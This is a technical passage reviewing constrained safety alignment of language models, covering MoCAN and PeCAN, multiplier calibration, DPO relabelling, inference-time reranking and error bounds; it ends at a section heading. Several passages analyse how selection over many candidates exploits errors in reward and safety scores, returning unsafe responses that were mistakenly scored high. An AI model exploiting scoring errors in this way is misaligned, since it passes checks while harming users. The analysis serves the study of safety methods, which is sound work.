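Take one pair. Let $p = \sigma(s_1 - s_0)$ be the probability that $y_1$ wins the draw, and let $q = \sigma(u_1 - u_0)$ be the probability the network implies. Averaged over the draw, the loss on this pair is

$$-p \ln q - (1-p) \ln(1-q).$$

This is smallest at $q = p$, which means $u_1 - u_0 = s_1 - s_0$ because $\sigma$ is strictly increasing. If that holds for every pair of responses to a prompt, then $u_\theta$ and $s$ differ by a constant that depends only on the prompt. Exponentiating and normalising gives $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{s/\beta}/Z$, which is the tilted policy at $\lambda^*$.

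In the worked example with responses A, B and C, the multiplier of 1.195 gives them combined scores of 0.805, 2.195 and 1.195, so B beats A in 80% of draws. The fit is correct when B is $0.6 \times e^{1.39} \approx 2.41$ times as likely as A, where 0.6 is the ratio under the reference model. The constrained optimum has the same ratio, with probabilities of 0.602 for B and 0.25 for A.

The randomness in step 5 is essential. If the higher-scoring response were always preferred, $p$ would be 1 and the loss would keep falling as $u_1 - u_0$ grew without limit. The best policy would then give only the top-scoring response, whatever the value of $\beta$. In the example, that policy always gives B and has an objective of −0.204, compared with 0.901 for the tilted policy.

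For this result, Huang and colleagues assume that the set of labelled pairs is large enough and that the network can represent every policy. They rely on earlier proofs, including one by Liu and colleagues. The distribution that generated the responses does not affect the solution, because the loss reaches its minimum on each pair separately. However, the derivation also needs the pairs to cover the responses that matter, because the loss determines probabilities only for responses that appear in some pair.

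Suppose the data for the worked example contained only comparisons of A with B. The fit would set the ratio of their probabilities at 2.41 but would not determine C's probability, because the loss doesn't depend on it. If C's probability fell to zero, the average safety score would be 0.41, below the required 0.5. If C took half the probability, the average would be 0.71.

Real data are much closer to this situation than to full coverage. A prompt has an enormous number of possible responses, and the training set may compare only a few. The loss depends only on the difference $u_+ - u_-$, so the network can lower it by making the loser less likely without making the winner more likely. The freed probability goes to responses that no pair contains. The probability the model gives each of those responses depends on how the network generalises, which the theorem doesn't describe.

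The conditions are also hard to satisfy together on a finite dataset. A network flexible enough to represent every policy can memorise the labels, and with one label per pair, the loss always falls as the gap between winner and loser widens. The loss then reaches its minimum only as the gap goes to infinity, even for pairs with equal scores. Many similar pairs with conflicting labels can prevent this, as can some restraint on training. Huang and colleagues trained for three epochs with weight decay and adjusted only small low-rank matrices added to the network (LoRA). These restraints make overfitting less likely but also shrink the set of reachable policies.

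### How much a label tells the network

When two scores are far apart, the draw in step 5 almost always has the same outcome. A gap of 5 gives the opposite label about 0.7% of the time. Each label carries Fisher information $p(1-p)$ about the gap, so estimating the gap with a standard error of one point takes roughly $1/\big(p(1-p)\big)$ labels.

| Gap in $s$ | Chance of the opposite label | Labels for a standard error of one point |
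|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 |
| 1 | 27% | 5 |
| 2 | 12% | 10 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 150 |
| 8 | 0.034% | 3,000 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 22,000 |

Huang and colleagues' prediction for $\lambda = 2$ implies that at least one pair of responses differs by 5.39 or more in safety score. A difference of 5.39 adds 10.8 to the gap in $s$, so if the rewards are equal, the less safe response wins about once in 48,000 draws. If most pairs have gaps of several points, most labels record which response is better but almost nothing about how much better.

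The size of the gap matters more when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 0.1$, an error of one point in the gap changes the ratio of two probabilities by a factor of $e^{10}$. This is often harmless, because a response has negligible probability whether it is 40 or 50 nats behind. It matters when the better response is also very rare under the reference model. The one-in-a-billion response from the earlier example needs a lead of about two points to become as likely as the reference model's usual answer, and a fitted lead of 1.5 would leave its odds against that answer at less than 1 in 300.

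MoCAN's first stage, the search for $\lambda^*$, exponentiates every score and is therefore sensitive to its exact value, while the second stage, the preference fit, depends mostly on which score is higher.

Soft labels avoid part of the problem. The developer already knows $p$ for each pair, so there is no need to draw a label, and the loss can be

$$-p \ln \sigma(u_1 - u_0) - (1 - p) \ln \sigma(u_0 - u_1).$$

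This loss is the average of the random-label loss over all possible draws. It has the same minimiser, no label noise, and needs no extra computation. Its minimum on each pair is at a finite gap, so a network that memorises the data reaches the correct gap instead of increasing it without bound. Huang and colleagues draw hard labels, as Liu and colleagues did.

However, soft labels don't make the loss more sensitive at wide gaps. Learning a gap of 4 where the true gap is 5 adds only 0.005 to the loss per pair, while learning 1 where the true gap is 0 adds 0.120. A squared error on the gap, $(u_1 - u_0 - s_1 + s_0)^2$, would penalize both mistakes equally and still be minimized by the tilted policy. But it would train the network to reproduce wide gaps that may be mostly noise. The score models were also trained on pairwise human labels, so the table applies to them too, and the labels behind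 a gap of 5 in the reward model provided little evidence about whether it should have been 4 or 7.

A developer can also compromise by keeping random labels but rescaling the scores. Nobody expressed a preference according to $r + \lambda^* g$, so the Bradley-Terry formula only encodes the score here, and its scale can be chosen freely. If a developer draws labels with probability $\sigma\big(\kappa(s_1 - s_0)\big)$ and replaces $\beta$ by $\kappa\beta$ in the loss, the minimiser stays the same. With $\kappa = 0.25$, a gap of 10 gives the opposite label 7.6% of the time, and one-point precision takes about 230 labels instead of 22,000. When the scores are equal, however, the same precision takes 64 labels instead of 4.

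### Fresh responses or an existing dataset

In step 4 of MoCAN, the developer can either sample both responses in each pair from the reference model or take pairs from a dataset that another process produced.

If the developer keeps the responses from step 1, they can be paired without generating or scoring new ones. With 128 scored responses, a prompt has 8,128 possible pairs, so 1,000 prompts give about 8.1 million. The weakness is coverage, as it was when estimating $\lambda^*$. If the sample contains none of the tilted policy's typical responses, the pairs only compare the reference model's common answers, and the network has to extrapolate to better ones.

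An existing dataset may contain safe, useful answers that the reference model almost never writes. Huang and colleagues use PKU-SafeRLHF-30K in their experiments. It has about 27,000 training pairs, and relabelling them takes one pass through each score model. Nobody knows exactly what distribution the dataset's responses came from, so it is difficult to tell which answers are missing. MoCAN replaces the dataset's human labels with its own.

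In the ideal case, both sources of pairs lead to the same policy. With a limited network or limited data, the choice matters because the loss averages over the pairs, so the network fits best where pairs are common. One could also mix the two sources, and using soft labels with the mixture would let every pair contribute without label noise. The paper doesn't compare these choices, so it is unclear how much they matter in practice.

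### What one fit buys

The method is "one-shot" for one choice of margin and $\beta$. If either changes, the stored scores can be reused, but the network must be trained again from the reference model. Huang and colleagues report about 15 hours per model on a single 48GB GPU, so the eight MoCAN models in their main comparison took roughly 120 hours. A developer who wants a model for every point on the trade-off curve needs as much training time as one who tries a list of hand-picked weights.

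A developer doesn't have to train a model for every multiplier, because the weights that estimate a tilted policy's average safety also estimate its average reward. The developer can use the stored scores to plot the predicted trade-off for hundreds of multipliers, pick one, and train only the model for that multiplier. This works only to the extent that the estimates are reliable.

The claim that MoCAN cuts running time by at least 25% is weaker than it sounds. It compares MoCAN's 15 hours with the 20 hours that a different paper reported for a constrained method on a faster GPU. The figure of 40 to 60 hours for Safe RLHF is an extrapolation from that 20-hour run. The 15 hours also exclude the time needed to train the two score models, which MoCAN takes as given.

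### Using the multiplier without training

Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, solves the same one-variable problem on a calibration set. It then passes the score $r + \lambda^* g$ to a procedure that steers a frozen model during generation, instead of training the model. A new safety requirement needs only a new $\lambda^*$, but every answer takes more compute. With best-of-20, the system generates 20 responses and computes 40 scores for each question.

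The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, both fine-tuned on the Alpaca instructions. The researchers trained a reward model and a cost model on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. With the cost's sign flipped, they required an average safety score of 4 for Llama, which was fairly safe to begin with, and −0.8 for Qwen. The calibrated multipliers were 0.6 and 2.0. For Llama they also tried a range of requirements with best-of-20:

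| Required average safety | Calibrated $\lambda$ | Average safety of best-of-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 0 | 3.503 |
| 3.50 | 0.066 | 3.641 |
| 3.75 | 0.266 | 3.887 |
| 4.00 | 0.605 | 4.131 |
| 4.25 | 1.662 | 4.376 |
| 4.50 | 17.373 | 4.519 |
| 5.00 | none found | |

The method meets every requirement that has a solution, mostly with about 0.13 to spare, as one might expect since it deliberately uses the upper end of the bootstrap range for $\lambda$. Raising the requirement from 4.00 to 4.50 increases the multiplier almost thirtyfold but the average safety score by only 0.39.

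The close match needs an explanation because best-of-$N$ doesn't sample from the tilted policy for which the theory derives $\lambda^*$. A response can be at most $N$ times as likely under best-of-$N$ as under the reference model, so best-of-20 stays within $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ nats of that model, while the tilted policy has no such limit. But the calibration also used 20 responses per prompt, so if $\beta$ is small enough for the calibration weights to saturate, the estimate directly simulates best-of-20. The multiplier would then be right for best-of-20 even if it were wrong for the tilted policy. Consistent with this, the paper recommends choosing $N$ at least as large as the number of calibration responses, because a smaller $N$ would not move as far from the base model as the calibration assumed.

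A sampler closer to the theory would draw one of the $N$ responses with probability equal to its softmax weight instead of always taking the best. The distribution of its output approaches the tilted policy as $N$ grows.

On 1,024 BeaverTails test prompts, the researchers scored the answers with separate reward and cost models that weren't used to select them. For Llama, LARA with best-of-20 had the best balance of helpfulness and safety among the methods that don't retrain the model. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a retraining method that adapts DPO to safety, and about as safe. Safe RLHF was better than both. At $\lambda = 0$ the answers were very harmful, and at $\lambda = 2$ they were less helpful than at 0.6 and only slightly safer.

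With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, best-of-20's helpfulness and safety scores were about the same at all three multipliers. The paper attributes this to GPT-4o-mini merging helpfulness and safety into one impression of quality. Its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate score models. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same judge rated answers as safer when $\lambda$ rose in the token-level methods below. The gains from reranking may be too small for an outside judge to detect, or specific to one family of score models.

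LARA also works with guided decoding, which adjusts the probability of each next token as the model writes. The exact tilted policy would choose the next token $t$ after a partial text $z$ with probability

$$\pi_\lambda(t \mid x, z) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(t \mid x, z)\; \mathbb{E}\left[e^{s(x,y)/\beta}\right],$$

where the expectation runs over the reference model's complete responses $y$ that begin with $z$ and $t$. Computing it for every candidate token is infeasible, so guided decoding replaces the expectation with $e^{w\,\hat s}$, where $\hat s$ is some score for the partial text and $w$ is a fixed weight. In these experiments $w$ was 2, and the decoder considered the 50 likeliest tokens at each step. Since $w$ stands in for $1/\beta$, a weight of 2 matches a multiplier calibrated at $\beta = 0.5$ and no other value. The paper calls the result a heuristic and claims no guarantee for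 it.

The methods differ in how they get $\hat s$. ARGS applies a reward model trained on complete responses to unfinished ones. PARGS trains a reward model on partial texts and assumes that each has the same label as the full response. CD-Q estimates the average score that the finished response will have. For Llama, the score models rated all three methods' answers as safer but less helpful than the fine-tuned model's. CD-Q was the safest, and GPT-4o-mini also ranked it highest of the three. Even CD-Q uses a plain average, whereas the exact formula averages exponentials, which gives much more weight to the highest-scoring completions.

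Another objection to any method that reranks with a fixed multiplier is that the constraint behind $\lambda^*$ applies only to an average, so best-of-$N$ can return an unsafe response if its reward is high enough. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) therefore argues that a fixed dual variable does not guarantee safety at inference time, and uses a fixed penalty on excess cost instead. With $N = 10$, it reports over 90% safe responses, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF. It also warns that increasing $N$ may no longer lead towards the best response when the score models have errors.

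A hard safety filter doesn't remove this risk. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses a system that discards responses a safety model rejects and returns the remaining one with the highest reward. If 1% of the model's responses are unsafe, pass the filter by mistake, and have a higher learned reward than any safe response, the system returns an unsafe answer about 18% of the time with 20 candidates, 63% with 100 and 99% with 500. The filter can still look excellent on average, because the outcome depends on which accepted responses have the highest rewards.

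LARA has no hard filter, and Wachi and colleagues present their setting as different. But taking a maximum over more candidates also favours responses whose combined score is mistakenly high. Wachi and colleagues prove that limiting how far selection can move from the distribution of accepted responses, measured by the $\chi^2$-divergence, bounds the chance of returning an unsafe response for every $N$. The limit doesn't remove unsafe responses that the filter has already accepted.

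## The version that uses only preference labels

MoCAN needs a reward model and a safety model, and developers don't always have them. PeCAN, the second algorithm of Huang and colleagues, starts from human labels instead. Each entry in its dataset holds a prompt, two responses, a label for the more helpful response and a separate label for the safer one. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Run DPO from the reference model on the helpfulness labels alone, which gives a model $\pi_{\text{help}}$. Do the same with the safety labels to get $\pi_{\text{safe}}$. These two are the pre-aligned models, and both runs use the same $\beta$.
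2. Draw responses from the reference model and record the log-probability of each one under the reference model and both pre-aligned models.
3. Average these records to estimate $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{safe}})$.
4. Minimise the dual function, written in terms of the log-probabilities, to get $\lambda^*$.
5. Relabel the response pairs in the dataset with scores computed from the same three models, as in MoCAN's labelling step, and run DPO on the new labels, again from the reference model.

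### Scores from two trained models

If DPO on the helpfulness labels reaches its exact optimum, $\pi_{\text{help}}$ is the reference model tilted by $r/\beta$. The same holds for $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ and $g/\beta$. Solving each formula for the score gives

$$r = \beta\,\ell_r + \beta \ln Z_r(x), \qquad g = \beta\,\ell_g + \beta \ln Z_g(x),$$

$$\ell_r = \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{help}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad \ell_g = \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{safe}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

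The developer can compute both log-ratios by running the models on the response, but can't compute $Z_r$ and $Z_g$. These terms change with the zero point of each score, which pairwise labels don't determine.

In the worked example with responses A, B and C and $\beta = 1$, exact pre-training would give:

| Response | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | $\pi_{\text{help}}$ | $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ | $\ell_r$ | True reward | $\ell_g$ | True safety |
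|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.784 | 0.119 | 0.450 | 2 | −1.434 | −1 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.173 | 0.528 | −0.550 | 1 | 0.566 | 1 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.042 | 0.352 | −1.550 | 0 | 0.566 | 1 |

For every response, the safety log-ratio is 0.434 below the true safety score and the helpfulness log-ratio is 1.550 below the true helpfulness score, so the differences between responses are exactly right.

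### The dual function in log-ratios

The dual function needs $h = g - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] - b$. Averaging the formula for $g$ over the reference model's responses gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = -\beta d + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\ln Z_g(x)], \qquad d = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{safe}}),$$

because the average of $\ln(\pi_{\text{safe}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over reference responses is minus that divergence. The reference model comes first in the KL term because the margin starts from the reference model's own average. Subtracting,

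$$h = \beta \ell_g + \beta d - b + \beta\big(\ln Z_g(x) - \mathbb{E}_x[\ln Z_g(x)]\big).$$

The last bracket still contains unknown terms, but its average over prompts is zero. Within each prompt it is a constant, so it comes out of the inner expectation of the dual function, and the outer expectation removes it. What remains is

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x \ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\ell_r + \lambda \ell_g}\big] + \lambda(\beta d - b) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\ln Z_r(x)].$$

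The final term is also unknown, but it doesn't contain $\lambda$, so dropping it doesn't change the minimiser. In the example, $d$ is 0.434. Adding $d$ to $\ell_g$ and subtracting the margin of 0.5 recovers the exact values of $h$, which are −1.5, 0.5 and 0.5.

An absolute threshold $\tau$ would replace $h$ with $g - \tau$. The dual function would then contain $\lambda\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\ln Z_g(x)] - \tau\big)$, in which the unknown average does not cancel. If the developer applied a threshold of 0.5 to the log-ratios in the example, the true average safety would have to reach 0.934, and the multiplier would be 2.333 instead of 1.195. Huang and colleagues call a preference-only method intractable under the threshold formulation. The only missing number, though, is the reference model's average safety on the threshold's scale. A developer who could estimate it, perhaps from labels that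 mark some of the reference model's responses as safe or unsafe, could turn the threshold into a margin.

The margin $b$ has the same units as the Bradley-Terry scores. At $\beta = 0.1$, a one-point difference in safety score between two responses corresponds to a ten-nat difference between their log-ratios.

### Three models compressed into one

Substituting the log-ratios into the tilted policy gives

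$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{help}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{safe}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

This is the helpfulness-only model, adjusted by how much safety training raised or lowered each response's probability. In the example with $\lambda = 1.195$, the formula gives probabilities of 0.250, 0.602 and 0.148, which is the constrained optimum.

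Combining the three models during decoding avoids the last fit but only approximates the product over whole responses. At each step the decoder multiplies their next-token probabilities in this way, renormalises and draws a token. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) gives an example with two models, combined by taking the square root of the product of their probabilities. In both models, the first token of a two-token response is 0 with probability 3/8 and 1 with probability 5/8. After token 0, both models give each of the two possible endings probability 1/2. After token 1, one model gives the first ending probability 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1.

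The token-by-token decoder chooses token 1 first with probability 5/8, because both models give it that probability. After token 1 the models disagree, so the combined weights of the two endings sum to only $2\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.6$, compared with 1 after token 0. Over whole responses, the two starts therefore have equal weight, $3/8 \times 1 = 5/8 \times 0.6$, and the correct probability of starting with token 1 is one half. The decoder's probability is wrong because it chooses the first token without accounting for the weights of the endings.

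The whole-response probability is proportional to the decoder's probability times the product of the normalising constants from every step. Kurennoy and colleagues use this to correct the decoder's error by generating several responses and moving from one to the next with a probability that depends on the ratio of their products. In the example, one such update brings the probability of token 1 from 5/8 to 17/32. They prove that when a response consists of many independent copies of the example, the number of candidates has to grow exponentially with length. Each two-token copy adds about 0.032 nats to the exponent, so 200 tokens would need roughly 25 candidates and 1,000 tokens about ten million.

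PeCAN's third fit avoids this problem because the DPO loss compares the probabilities of complete responses, so its minimiser is the whole-response product. It also leaves only one model to run. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) blends a reference model with one aligned model during decoding, using a per-token approximation, which doubles decoding time and memory. Combining PeCAN's models this way would require running three. The third fit still has its own errors, including those from the poor coverage of responses that also affects MoCAN.

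### Counting the fits

PeCAN requires three DPO fits, two for the pre-aligned models and one for the final model. Huang and colleagues report 15 hours per model, so the first finished model takes about 45 hours on one GPU. MoCAN requires one fit but also needs two score models, so a developer who has only preference labels trains three networks with either method. With both methods, each additional margin requires one more fit. PeCAN requires less training than MoCAN only when suitable aligned models already exist.

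PeCAN already has the helpfulness-only model, so it can draw samples from that model without an extra training run. These samples can make the estimate of the multiplier more accurate.

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, get by without the safety-only model. They train $\pi_{\text{help}}$ with DPO, then fit the human safety labels directly. After the reference model cancels from their loss, it becomes

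$$-\ln \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{safer}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{help}}(y_{\text{safer}} \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{other}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{help}}(y_{\text{other}} \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

This is ordinary DPO with the helpfulness-only model as the reference and $\beta/\lambda$ as the penalty strength. It works because the reward tilt and the safety tilt can be applied one after the other.

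The paper counts two models for this method and three for PeCAN, but this method retrains its second model in every round of the search for $\lambda$, so it mainly saves memory. It looks attractive to combine the two methods by finding $\lambda^*$ from the log-ratios, as in PeCAN, and then fitting the human safety labels with this loss. That still takes three fits, but errors in the implicit safety scores would then affect only the multiplier and not the labels.

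### Pre-aligned models with a different $\beta$

A developer may want to reuse models that somebody else trained with another penalty strength. If the helpfulness-only model used $\beta_r$ and the safety-only model $\beta_g$, the scores are $\beta_r \ell_r$ and $\beta_g \ell_g$, again up to terms that depend only on the prompt. Huang and colleagues adjust the dual function accordingly:

$$\mathbb{E}_x \ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\exp\left(\frac{\beta_r}{\beta}\ell_r + \lambda\frac{\beta_g}{\beta}\ell_g\right)\right] + \lambda\,\frac{\beta_g d - b}{\beta}.$$

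The final fit then uses the score $\beta_r \ell_r + \lambda^* \beta_g \ell_g$ to draw its labels. The target policy is

$$\pi_\lambda \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{help}}^{\,\beta_r/\beta}\;\; \pi_{\text{safe}}^{\,\lambda\beta_g/\beta}\;\; \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1 - (\beta_r + \lambda\beta_g)/\beta}.$$

The exponents can get large. One PeCAN model whose answers the paper prints has $\beta = 0.025$ and $\lambda = 3.2$, while its pre-aligned models used $\beta = 0.1$. Its target is $\pi_{\text{help}}^{4}\, \pi_{\text{safe}}^{12.8}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}^{-15.8}$, so an error of one nat in the safety log-ratio changes the log of the target probability by 12.8 nats, apart from normalisation. If both pre-aligned models instead used the smaller value $\beta/(1+\lambda)$, the exponent on the reference model would be zero, and the log of the target would be a weighted average of the two models' log-probabilities,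 again apart from normalisation. Kurennoy and colleagues study this case and point out that the product is guaranteed to match the best policy only if each component model is exactly optimal for the same reference and penalty.

### How accurate the implicit scores are

Everything above assumes that both pre-training runs reached their exact optimum. In practice, each run fits a network of limited capacity to a finite set of labels, and several groups have compared the network's implied scores with those of an ordinary reward model.

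*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares ordinary and implicit reward models trained on the same preference data, using models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. On test pairs like the training data, the two were about equally good at picking the response that annotators preferred. On pairs from other sources, the implicit model was less accurate by 3 percentage points on average and by up to 7, and the ordinary model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons. This matters for PeCAN, which trains on one set of responses and estimates $\lambda^*$ on responses from the reference model. The paper also tests a step similar to PeCAN's relabelling, using each kind of score to label new pairs for further DPO training. After two rounds, the model trained on the ordinary reward model's labels beat GPT-4 on 13.86% of prompts,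 compared with 11.13% for the model trained on implicit-score labels.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) found lower validation accuracy for DPO's implicit reward on a summarisation task, across three model sizes and four random seeds, even though the data source did not change. One explanation it offers is that a difference of log-probabilities is harder to optimise than a separate output.

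Accuracy only measures whether the better response gets the higher score. PeCAN exponentiates the scores, so it also needs the right gaps between them. A reliability diagram tests this by grouping test pairs by the predicted probability that one response wins, then plotting the share of pairs in each group where annotators preferred that response. If the scores are well calibrated, responses with a predicted 80% chance of winning win about 80% of the time. Exact pre-training would pass this test, because the minimiser of the DPO loss reproduces the Bradley-Terry probabilities.

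Huang and colleagues drew these diagrams for MoCAN's score models and for the log-ratios of PeCAN's pre-aligned models, on the test set and for both helpfulness and safety. The score models were better calibrated overall, which they give as part of the reason PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN in their evaluation. They don't report a summary figure for the calibration error. They also don't say whether they multiplied the log-ratios by $\beta$ before converting them to probabilities. Without that factor, every gap would be ten times too wide at $\beta = 0.1$, and even a perfect fit would look overconfident.

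The comparison doesn't show that DPO is the cause, either. Dai and colleagues trained the score models in a separate project, so the two sides differ in more than the loss. PeCAN also isn't always the less safe of the two. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) re-ran both methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, and PeCAN complied with fewer harmful prompts on six of seven benchmarks.

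### How the errors reach the multiplier and the labels

An error that is the same for every response to a prompt does no harm, because it cancels like the unknown terms above. What matters is an error that changes the gaps between responses. The simplest case is a log-ratio whose gaps are all too wide or too narrow by the same factor. In the worked example, with a required margin of 0.5, the effects are:

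| Error | Estimated $\lambda^*$ | True safety gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.195 | 0.50 |
| Safety gaps doubled | 0.451 | 0.25 |
| Safety gaps reduced by a quarter | 1.934 | 0.67 |
| Safety gaps halved | none finite | |
| Reward gaps doubled | 1.761 | 0.50 |

If the safety gaps are twice their true size, the policy seems to gain 0.5 when it has gained 0.25, and the search stops too early. If they are half their true size, the margin looks unattainable. When the errors are in the reward gaps, the policy still meets the margin because the multiplier rises to compensate, but the objective falls from 0.901 to 0.863.

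Errors that vary at random from response to response also make the model less safe than required. The tilt favours responses with high estimated safety, and some of them score high only because of the error. In the earlier example, the safety scores of the reference model's responses follow a standard normal distribution. If each score also has an independent normal error with standard deviation $s$, the estimated gain is $1 + s^2$ times the true one, so the policy achieves a gain of only $b/(1+s^2)$. This is 80% of the required margin $b$ when $s = 0.5$ and half of it when $s = 1$.

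The same errors also affect the labels. The final fit draws its pseudo-preferences from $\ell_r + \lambda^* \ell_g$, so a response that the safety log-ratio overrates wins more comparisons than it should, and the model learns to give it more often. The developer would not see this in PeCAN's own estimate of the safety gain, because that estimate relies on the same log-ratios. Huang and colleagues left PeCAN out of their test of whether trained models meet the margin, because it has no separate safety model to measure safety with.

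The multiplier may also be poorly suited to the pairs it is used to label. The developer estimates $\lambda^*$ on fresh responses from the reference model, but PeCAN relabels pairs from the dataset that trained the pre-aligned models. Those models may have partly memorised the human labels on these pairs, so the score gaps are probably wider there than on the fresh responses.

Some researchers try to fix the scale during training. *Cal-DPO* (2024) adds a squared-error term that pulls the log-ratio towards the true reward divided by $\beta$. This term requires a numerical reward, and PeCAN is meant to work without one.

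A less demanding correction uses only held-out human labels. The developer can choose the $\beta_g$ for which $\sigma(\beta_g \Delta\ell_g)$ best predicts the annotators' safety choices, where $\Delta\ell_g$ is the difference between the log-ratios of the two responses. The same fit is then done for helpfulness. The fitted values replace the training values in the formulas for pre-aligned models with different penalties. This also works for a downloaded model whose $\beta$ was never published, provided its reference model is available. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) notes that some public DPO models have no available reference model.

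Rescaling removes the errors in the table and, approximately, the shortfall that random errors cause in the normal example, but it can't change how a log-ratio ranks the responses. The fitted value is reliable only for responses like those in the held-out pairs, so the most useful labels would be on pairs drawn from the reference model.

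## What is proved when the scores and the preference data are imperfect

The multiplier and the final policy both depend on estimated scores, whether these come from score models or from log-ratios. Huang and colleagues take the size of the score errors as given and bound how much safety and helpfulness the policy can lose. Latham and Moharrami bound the score errors themselves in terms of the number of labelled pairs.

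### The stability theorem

Let $\hat r$ and $\hat g$ be the estimated scores, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that solves the constrained problem with them. To measure the error, draw a prompt and two responses from the reference model and compare the estimated gap in safety score with the true gap:

$$\varepsilon_g^2 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat g(x,y_1) - \hat g(x,y_0) - g(x,y_1) + g(x,y_0)\big)^2\Big].$$

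The error in reward, $\varepsilon_r$, has the same form. Both use gaps, so a shift that depends only on the prompt does not count as an error. Write $\chi^2(\pi)$ for the $\chi^2$-divergence of a policy from the reference model, averaged over prompts. The detailed version of the theorem, which Huang and colleagues put in an appendix, then reads

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] \;\ge\; b - \frac{\varepsilon_g}{\sqrt 2}\Big(1 + \sqrt{1 + \chi^2(\hat\pi)}\Big),$$

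$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi^*) - \frac{\varepsilon_r}{\sqrt 2}\Big(\sqrt{1 + \chi^2(\hat\pi)} + \sqrt{1 + \chi^2(\pi^*)}\Big).$$

Their notation differs slightly, because their divergence is half the usual $\chi^2$. The proof goes as follows.

1. $\hat\pi$ meets the margin when $\hat g$ does the scoring. Its true gain can therefore fall short of $b$ only by as much as the errors in $\hat g$ mislead, on average, under $\hat\pi$ and under the reference model.
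2. Remove each prompt's average error. Under the reference model, the remaining error has a root-mean-square size of $\varepsilon_g/\sqrt2$, since the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one.
3. An average under $\hat\pi$ is an average under the reference model with weights $\hat\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, it is at most the root-mean-square weight, $\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\hat\pi)}$, times the root-mean-square error.
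4. For the objective, suppose $\pi^*$ also meets the margin under $\hat g$. Then $\hat\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi^*$ under the estimated reward, and going back to the true reward costs one error term for each policy.

A small change tightens the printed bound. After step 2 the error averages exactly zero under the reference model, so one can apply Cauchy-Schwarz to the weights minus one. The loss in safety is then at most $\varepsilon_g\sqrt{\chi^2(\hat\pi)/2}$, which goes to zero as $\hat\pi$ approaches the reference model. The printed bound still allows a loss of $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon_g$ in that limit.

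### How large the factor is

Suppose a policy gives only responses from a set that has probability 1/128 under the reference model, and keeps their relative probabilities. Each response in the set becomes 128 times as likely, so its weight is 128. The mean square of the weights under the reference model is $128^2/128 = 128$, so the factor on $\varepsilon_g$ in step 3 is $\sqrt{128/2} = 8$.

| Reference probability of the responses the policy keeps | KL divergence in nats | Factor on the score error |
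|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 1/128 | 4.9 | 8 |
| 1/10,000 | 9.2 | 71 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 13.8 | 707 |

The worst case can happen. Suppose the safety model scores every response correctly except for one in 128, which it overrates by 5 points. The error $\varepsilon_g$ is only 0.62, and a check on ordinary responses from the reference model would probably miss the problem. The tilt favours the overrated responses, and if the policy gives only those, its true gain is 4.96 points below the estimated one, which is exactly the gap the improved bound allows.

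In other cases the bound is far too pessimistic. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, a margin of 1, and independent errors with standard deviation 0.5 in the safety scores, the true shortfall is 0.2 for any $\beta$. The theorem allows a shortfall of 1.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about $4 \times 10^{21}$ at $\beta = 0.1$, because the reward tilt takes the policy very far from the reference model. Huang and colleagues note that the divergences are finite when the scores are bounded, but they can still be enormous. If both scores lie between −1 and 1, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ can reach about 240 million. The short version of the theorem in their main text gives the losses as $\mathcal{O}(\varepsilon_r)$ and $\mathcal{O}(\varepsilon_g)$, which hides this factor.

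More labels reduce the errors slowly. Huang and colleagues cite a result that $\varepsilon_r^2$ falls in proportion to $1/N$ for $N$ independent preference pairs, so halving the error takes four times as many pairs. The result requires that the responses in those pairs come from the reference model and that the family of reward models contain the true reward. If the responses come from another source, $\varepsilon_r$ can be larger than this rate suggests.

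### The theorem's conditions

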